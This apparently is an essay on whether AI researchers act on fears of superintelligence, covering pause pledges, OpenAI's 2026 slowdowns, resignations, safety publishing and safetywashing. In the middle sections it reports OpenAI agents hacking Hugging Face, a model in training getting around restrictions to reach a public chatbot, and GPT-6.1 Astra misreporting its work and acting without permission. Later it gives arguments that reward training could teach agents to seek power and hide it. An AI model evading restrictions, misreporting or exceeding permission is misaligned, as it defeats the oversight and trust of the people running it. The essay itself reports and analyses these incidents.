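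Yet he is steering OpenAI's research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that he does not think speeding up research is right for the field as a whole. Someone willing to slow down if others did might draw the same distinction between what OpenAI should do in the present race and what everyone should do together.

But some of his reasons for continuing have nothing to do with the race to be first. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defense, for example to secure infrastructure against hostile AI agents. He also says that alignment has usually progressed along with AI in general. An agreement among the leading companies would only partly weaken the defense argument, since criminals and secret projects would remain, and it wouldn't affect the alignment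 argument. Even if every major rival agreed to slow down, he might want to slow down less than his warning suggests.

The essay also came at an awkward time, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Earlier letters asked for more

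In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, which is the kind of assurance that company staff now say they need. Leading academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year.

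Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, interviewed early signers of that letter for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of them were worried that AI would soon threaten humanity itself, and many did not believe that companies would pause.

In October 2025 the institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reports that hundreds of scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists signed at the start. No one appears to have published a count of how many signatories worked at frontier companies, which would show how many staff would back a ban that also bound their rivals.

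The heads of the leading companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, which asked for no restrictions. Several company leaders then signed the 2026 petition, which asked only for tools. So they have mostly signed texts that would not oblige them to stop anything. They may have had good reasons to turn down a pause in 2023, when the models were much weaker. But if their only objection had been the lack of assurance that others would pause too, more of them should have supported a pause that bound everyone.

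### Promises to pause

Companies once promised to stop without waiting for anyone else. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, quoting their promises in a letter that thezvi reprints. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its safety procedures. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. OpenAI said the same year that it would "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards.

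By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now made their promises depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But these offers depended on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first, or specified what would start or end a pause and who would judge.

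The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, so it is not neutral, but the change it describes is important. A company that would gladly slow down with others might drop a promise to slow down alone after seeing its rivals speed up. A company that just wanted to keep going would also prefer a promise whose conditions nobody expects to be met. The vagueness counts against the companies, because one that wanted a joint slowdown would have strong reason to say exactly what it was offering.

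### OpenAI slows down alone

OpenAI then slowed part of its work, despite the competitive pressure that the signers had said makes this so hard. It did so after its agents hacked Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It added monitoring that it estimated would increase the computing cost of the monitored work by about 20%, and it said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because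 of cyber concerns. DIGIT reports that Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

The slowdown was limited. OpenAI announced no halt to pretraining, and some work on Astra continued under the new safeguards. On August 28, ten days after describing the pause, the company began training a significantly more powerful model. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as critical for cybersecurity, initially to a small group of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI could fairly say that it kept its old promise by adding safeguards before continuing, though a critic could reply that the company itself decided when the safeguards were strong enough.

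Another scare came within weeks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20 a model in training got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had to pause within 30 minutes if they could not rule out a serious breach, though it is unclear whether the rule covered this alert. The company then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

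On September 28 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety and another signer, said the model did not meet the company's standards. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These faults would also have annoyed customers, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold it. A company can also keep training its next model while it withholds the current one.

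Still, these decisions are better evidence than a signature, because OpenAI gave something up and no rival had promised to do the same. They show that a company can slow down alone for some weeks, at least when the danger is to its own systems and reputation, so the usual claim that no company can is too strong. No company has yet faced the much harder test of whether it would stop for months over a danger that falls mostly on everyone else.

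Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that each company should stop now, even if the others don't. He says the companies aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger is now so great and because one company's stopping makes it easier for others to follow. He concedes that his argument depends on how great the danger is. OpenAI's slowdown gave rivals a chance to follow, but none appears to have announced a matching one in August. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea.

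### How to find out

The statements and actions of signers and companies are consistent with a willingness to accept a limit on self-improving AI if it applied to everyone. There is much less evidence that they would accept slower progress than today's. In Grace and colleagues' survey, only about a third of researchers wanted slower progress, even if everyone slowed equally.

A good test would be an enforceable agreement that took effect only once every major developer had signed. In both games described earlier, each company does better when all slow than when all race, and a company would lose nothing by signing if a rival refused. A company that refused to sign would show that it either preferred the race or did not trust the enforcement. It would have to say which, and if the problem was enforcement, outsiders could try to fix it.

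Companies that want assurance should also welcome inspection. Pachocki suggests that outside auditors could enforce safety standards. But Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can want audits and still object to a badly written audit law, but if it opposed every version, its calls for coordination would be hard to believe.

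So far the US government has shown little interest in providing the assurance. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. But the companies may not need to wait for the government. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves. On September 4 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to start immediately, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026).

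Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggests using a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the government approve agreements between companies and protect the companies from antitrust claims. If the companies had that protection and still could not agree on terms, the lack of assurance that others would slow down too would no longer explain why they kept racing.

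Staff could also pressure their own employers. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired, and he was back within days. The 2026 signers addressed their request to Washington and made no threats. A few hundred of them could tell their companies that they would stop work on self-improving AI as soon as staff at rival companies made the same promise. That would show that they meant it and give those rivals some of the assurance that everyone says is missing.

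## Who leaves, who stays and who joins

Since 2023, researchers who objected to how their company handled the danger have mostly left one at a time. This table lists eleven of the best-known departures that the person leaving or the press connected with safety, with Coxon's for comparison.

| Person | Left | Main work | Reason given | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Capabilities | To speak freely about the dangers | Public warnings |
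| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety | Its culture made thorough safety testing hard | Testified to the US Senate |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance | Lost trust in its leaders | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Both | A new project | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety | Products came before safety | Anthropic |
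| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Both | To concentrate on alignment | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Policy | More impact from outside | Founded a nonprofit that works on AI audits |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safety | Nothing specific | Poetry, among other things |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, about August 2026 | Capabilities | Doubted that Anthropic makes the world better off | Essays on the industry |
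| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Capabilities | The race to superintelligence | Said he was leaving the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Safety reports | Too little care | Not announced |

Hinton is the most famous capabilities researcher to leave in order to warn people. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

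Apart from Kokotajlo and Coxon, none of these people appears to have disclosed a large financial loss. Hinton was 75 and could have retired anyway.

Only Hinton, Zarkesh and Coxon had worked mainly on capabilities. So researchers who fear superintelligence and build it anyway, whose conduct is hardest to explain, leave in public least often. This doesn't prove that they act on their fears less than safety researchers do, because people who are already frightened usually look for safety jobs. Safety teams therefore start with more people who might leave over safety.

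### Fewer protests than the headlines suggest

Some departures were plainly protests. Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team charged with controlling superintelligence, wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had publicly promised his team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly never got it. Robinson quit after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes him as saying the company "has thrived by trial and error", which he thinks no longer works. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake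 from causing a disaster.

Other departures are harder to attribute to safety concerns. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* says Sutskever left over disagreements about safety research, but his own announcement said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Schulman said explicitly that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". But Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving, and his plans included writing poetry.

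The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a New York Times essay, and news reports grouped the two together. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* explains that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because she thought it could lead OpenAI to manipulate users who had confided in the chatbot. Two founders of Musk's company xAI also left that week, which meant half the founding team had gone. Tech Brew (2026) describes their farewells as amicable. AI companies often lose senior people, so a list of departures compiled after a frightening week will include several unrelated to fears of extinction.

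OpenAI also dissolved several of the teams these people worked in. It disbanded Leike's team after he and Sutskever resigned, and the "AGI readiness" team when Brundage resigned, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company closed another team, Mission Alignment, after 16 months and made its leader "chief futurist". A safety researcher whose team is about to be closed has a career reason to leave as well as a moral one.

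### Where they went

Three of the eleven joined or founded another company trying to build very advanced AI. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make safe superintelligence its only product. Anthropic's founders had set the precedent when they left OpenAI.

When Leike moved to Anthropic, he kept doing alignment research and changed only the company that benefited from it, as someone who accepts Anthropic's bet would. Anthropic would have been an odd choice if he had concluded that nobody should be building superintelligence.

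The three who left Anthropic in 2026 do not appear to have joined another frontier company. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, The Next Web reports, though he later left open the possibility of going back. Zarkesh spent the next three months talking to people at other companies and in AI safety. They may have thought of Anthropic as the careful developer, which would leave them no obvious next company to try once they lost faith in it. But three people are too few to establish a pattern.

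Many moves had no visible connection to safety. At least seven OpenAI researchers went to Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*. A year earlier, Meta was the only one of the four leading developers that had not expressed concern about catastrophic risk, so the researchers probably weren't drawn by a reputation for caution.

### What leavers were free to say

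OpenAI's exit terms make it hard to interpret the silence of researchers who left before May 2024. The company asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the agreements also barred people from acknowledging that the agreements existed. A researcher who left in despair could therefore have stayed silent without being able to explain why.

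Kokotajlo refused to sign. The journalist Kelsey Piper then described the terms in Vox. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from their promises. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to:

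- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- let staff criticize the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

By September 2026, OpenAI's staff were speaking freely about their concerns with AI and the company. Mikita Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. About three weeks later, the company fired both men and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, who had warned about the speed of recursive self-improvement. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*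 quotes their posts.

OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* adds that the three feared the company's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement.

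Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. A researcher who shares information with an outside evaluator now has to wonder what is allowed, and might decide it is safer to resign quietly or say nothing.

### Against the headcount

Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 by the time it filed to go public, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. At least four in five of its staff had therefore joined within two years, well after its leaders began warning about catastrophe. Three people in the table left in the same period. Joining is far more common than leaving, and any explanation of why people build these systems has to account for why people join.

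Good figures on who stays are scarce. The most quoted come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's career histories but has no access to the companies' records. In 2025 it estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. The Anthropic figure covers people hired when the company was small, long before the listing made many of them rich, so it may not describe the company now.

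It still allows a rough calculation. Losing 20% in two years means losing about 10% a year. If Anthropic averaged 3,000 employees between late 2024 and late 2026 and lost them at that rate, around 600 people left. Only a handful of their reasons are public. The number who left may be much lower, since Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, writes that "Not many people leave Anthropic". But even if only 100 left, we could infer very little about the other 97 from three known protests.

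No frontier company appears to publish the share of its staff who work on safety. For OpenAI, the closest figure is a count Kokotajlo gave to Fortune (2024). He said that about 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI and that departures had left about 16. He thought those who left had given up individually, without coordinating. OpenAI had more than a thousand employees at the time, so by his count losing nearly half of the people most worried about catastrophe would have reduced its total headcount by about 1%, too little to stand out in the company's overall turnover.

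Headcounts also miss people who change jobs without changing employers. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. If any of them asked to move because they were frightened, they acted on their belief about as clearly as Leike did, but the figures would count them as having stayed.

### Joining with the risk in view

Paul Christiano announced on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial company, according to Raj (2026) in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

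When Christiano joined the OpenAI board, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He stresses that these figures are his subjective beliefs and don't come from a model. Together they imply that the risk rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. He also writes that neither the industry nor OpenAI is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

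He argues that AI systems may be able to do all the work of AI research within months, or not for several years. He thinks six months of the recursive self-improvement that followed could produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Companies train their agents by reinforcement learning to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing if that earns more reward. He thinks the recent incidents show that this problem is no longer just theoretical, and that rapid progress would make the agents harder to align and a failure more harmful.

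He says he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He believes developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers, but that reaching an acceptable level of risk would take national and international coordination. He says his appointment is not an endorsement and asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify.

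Christiano's reasons for joining OpenAI don't depend on it being the most careful developer, or even on it doing more good than harm. He is going there to oversee the company, and if he fails, the main harm may be that his reputation makes OpenAI look safer than it is. His disclaimer about endorsement suggests that he anticipated this risk. His reasoning resembles Carlsmith's defense of safety jobs at Anthropic, and it does no more than that defense to justify work on pretraining.

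### The advice on taking such jobs

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, makes much the same distinction. In its main article on frontier companies, it recommends considering jobs in alignment, security and safety policy, even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall. It says that most other jobs there, from making models larger to marketing and human resources, mainly speed up the race. It recommends avoiding these unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Koehler (2024), introducing the current version of the article, wrote that events since the previous year had made the organization more concerned about such jobs.

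80,000 Hours' practical advice is mostly about staying able to leave. It advises employees to save money, keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, and watch for offers that would move them from safety into other work. It has heard of companies suggesting such a move to people who apply for safety jobs. It also warns that new colleagues may give a biased picture of the good the company does, even if they are honest, because the company selected people who believe in it.

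In its article, 80,000 Hours discloses its own ties to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, co-founded its largest funder. Those ties don't make the advice wrong, and most of it would tend to keep people out of Anthropic's capabilities jobs. In *What should you do next?*, a newer page for people already at these companies, 80,000 Hours says their influence "may disappear soon". The page's examples include Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, who left OpenAI's governance team and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

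Amodei thinks people can influence the industry through their choice of employer. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the claim is testable, since recruiters at rival companies would know how often candidates give such reasons.

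### The people who never applied

The people most alarmed by superintelligence may never have applied for jobs building it. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to work at a frontier company and 300 of them think the work is unacceptably dangerous. If 240 of those 300 never apply and another 20 leave within a few years, 40 remain. If the other 700 all join and stay, the company employs 740 people, about 5% of whom think their own work is unacceptably dangerous.

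Of the 300, 260 (87%) acted on their belief, but an outsider who met only the other 40 would ask why people who hold this belief don't act on it. Nobody knows the true numbers, and 240 refusals may be far too many, but surveys of current staff can't show how many people stayed away, and newspapers don't report it when someone decides not to apply for a job.

Selection may work in the other direction at Anthropic, which recruits partly by telling worried people that they are needed. Its employees could then be more afraid of AI than other qualified people. This may be why so many of its senior staff give alarming odds, and it means that the level of fear inside Anthropic is not good evidence of what other engineers think.

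Quiet departures also distort the record. Zarkesh left without a public statement and spoke only after about three months, when "recent events" made it feel necessary. Without the resulting essay, Zarkesh's exit would have stayed unexplained. People who speak publicly about leaving are also more likely to have savings, a public reputation or no wish to work in the industry again, so their reasons may differ from those of people who leave quietly.

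### What the leavers objected to

Those who did give reasons mostly complained about a particular company. Kokotajlo had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, and Robinson to its lack of care. Zarkesh came to think that Anthropic had sped up the race and that its hostility to competitors and China had made cooperation harder.

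This supports the idea that many worried people take these jobs because they trust someone to build superintelligence carefully. If they had only wanted the money, they would not have left over a loss of trust, and if they had thought no company should build superintelligence, they would not have needed to be disappointed first. Coxon comes closest to objecting to building it at all. Another explanation is possible, though, because employees know their own company's failings best, and it is easier to tell former colleagues "my managers broke their promises" than "none of us should be doing this".

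Zarkesh also gives some of the best first-hand evidence for motivated reasoning. An employee who accepts Anthropic's bet and then starts to think better of OpenAI has to think worse of their own work. Zarkesh found this deeply unsettling and didn't see the full extent of the bias until after leaving. But Zarkesh also had hundreds of conversations with outsiders in those months, and learning new things is a good reason to change one's mind. Even a researcher who has left can't easily tell how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from no longer needing to defend the job.

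Employment records are even less useful for learning why people stay. A pretraining engineer who has been at Anthropic for three years may think the danger is small, may think the company is humanity's best chance, may be waiting for shares to vest, or may have meant to leave since last spring. 80,000 Hours reports that high pay keeps some people in these jobs longer than they think they should stay, which is close to the weakness of will that hardly anyone admits to in public. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many, and finding out would mean asking staff in confidence whether they think they ought to leave, then checking a year later who had gone.

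## What researchers choose to work on and publish

Researchers who fear superintelligence can act on that fear by changing what they study, without resigning. Published papers record these choices for thousands of people, including many who have never answered a survey. In 2023, 70% of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, while about 1.5% of papers at the leading conferences were about safety. That share has since more than quadrupled, but it is much less clear how many of these papers' authors fear losing control of AI.

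### Counting safety papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025 to test whether safety research neglects harm to Black people. They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which excluded work on making ordinary models more reliable. A language model read each title and abstract and flagged 3,172 papers that might be about safety. A second pass dropped those that treated safety as a side issue, leaving 2,182. Another company's model repeated both passes on samples and agreed with 98% of the decisions in the first and 85% in the second. A human reader checked the disagreements and sided with the original label 73% of the time.

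Other counts differ in what they include. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, uses a similar definition for three conferences. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) uses a keyword search and includes topics such as hate speech. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publishing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes training a classifier to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety.

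| Papers counted | What counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI conferences | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Three machine-learning conferences | Much the same | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Leading AI conferences | Also hate speech, harmful content and factual errors | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 16% at the companies, 12% at the universities |
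| English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Anything commonly linked to safety | About 3% |

The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year. The last row shows the safety totals in ETO's *AI safety* as a share of ETO's totals for all AI research. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical applications at roughly 10% of AI research.

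Research that meets the narrow definition grew thirteenfold in five years, while research found by the broad keyword search grew by only a third in three years. So the growth is mostly in research on highly capable systems, as one would expect if more researchers were worried about them. But it could also have come from researchers studying what was new and available, since such systems barely existed in 2020.

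The newcomers may not share the founders' fears. The forum post reports links to a list of AI safety organizations and funders for five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of 954 in 2026. The post also cautions that papers were not scored for relevance to human extinction.

The choice of topics gives another reason for caution. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% of safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks, or containing untrustworthy models. Counting only those 28 understates the interest in control, because interpretability and alignment training could also help people control a superintelligence, though researchers could do either without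 thinking about superintelligence.

The share of a company's AI articles that concern safety is also a poor measure of fear. By ETO's broad definition, safety accounts for 4.5% of AI articles with American authors, but 8% of Amazon's, 7% of Meta's and 5% of Nvidia's. Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have all dismissed fears of an AI takeover. A simple explanation for their companies' higher shares is that ETO's definition includes fairness and data poisoning, which matter to any company that sells AI, though the companies' researchers may also disagree with the three men.

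### What companies publish about safety

Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry about extinction and therefore look for danger inside the model. If this explanation is right, concern about catastrophe affects what companies publish.

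*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback. Another 19 were about interpretability. Only one was about deliberately creating a misaligned model to study it, and none was about limiting the harm a misaligned model could do.

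The biggest group also has the most obvious commercial value, since customers want models that do what they ask. A researcher who fears AI and a product manager could both have chosen it. Delaney and colleagues note that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary, and training with human feedback is the best-known example of the overlap.

### How a safety method became a product

A pretrained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes it more useful in three steps:

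1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. If it gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ). An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which might otherwise find strange answers that score well but that people dislike.

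Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, without writing a formula for a good one. This mattered for safety because people often can't specify what they want, and a powerful system that pursues a badly specified goal could do great harm. But people can't reliably reward good work they don't understand, and this weakness of RLHF gets worse as AI improves.

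Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also succeeded commercially. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, that November.

Two months later Christiano (2023) defended research on RLHF in a post on LessWrong. He argued that more ambitious ways of supervising AI build on the same techniques, and that researchers learn where a simple method fails by trying it. He expected that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway. His rough guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI only a few days closer. But he didn't think every improvement to RLHF counted as safety work, and he wanted researchers to explain which serious failure their work would help prevent.

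A critic replied that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that most of its success came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano thought that training on good sample conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He thought people had underestimated language models, and ChatGPT let them see for themselves what the models could do.

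Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect. The critic estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of it, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic expected more harm, because this money was more likely than most to go towards AGI and because ChatGPT might have made the race much worse.

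Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards some users in early 2023, gave the critic some support. The critic believed, but did not know, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF may have made the difference in whether a chatbot was fit to sell. But another commenter pointed to Character.AI, whose chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely mostly on prompts and sample dialogue.

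The critic also thought that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was motivated by safety and would have turned the work down if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. RLHF probably did remove one, although nobody knows how long it would otherwise have lasted. Christiano's papers are good evidence that he was worried about AI, but they don't help much in judging whether he made it safer.

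### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether higher scores on safety tests reflect anything beyond greater general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capabilities score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (71% of it). Safety tests were scored so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

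| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
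| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety tests tracked capability at least as well as most capability tests do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were too closely tied to capability. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores on those tests and announce progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

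They suggest three reasons for this. Companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything a safety team produces is safety research. This assumption can mislead sincere researchers about their own work.

A property with a high correlation can still be important. A model that recognizes moral considerations may well be safer than one that doesn't, and a training method could improve this recognition without making the model larger. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that making models bigger won't solve. The weaker correlations are also uncertain, because with only 26 models, a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

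These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may be different now. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a correlation of 0.78. Its makers hoped it would help research on supervising advanced AI, but it has since become a standard test of capability that companies quote when they release a model. Researchers still depend heavily on such tests, and Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics.

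### What companies keep to themselves

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the training method, citing competition and safety. Those two reasons are hard to separate, because someone who accepts Anthropic's bet would want to keep useful discoveries from less careful rivals, and a company that only wants to make money would keep the same secrets.

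Delaney and colleagues list reasons for withholding safety research too. Publishing it may help competitors build better models, show attackers how to defeat safeguards or give foreign governments an advantage. Researchers also sometimes don't want to write a paper.

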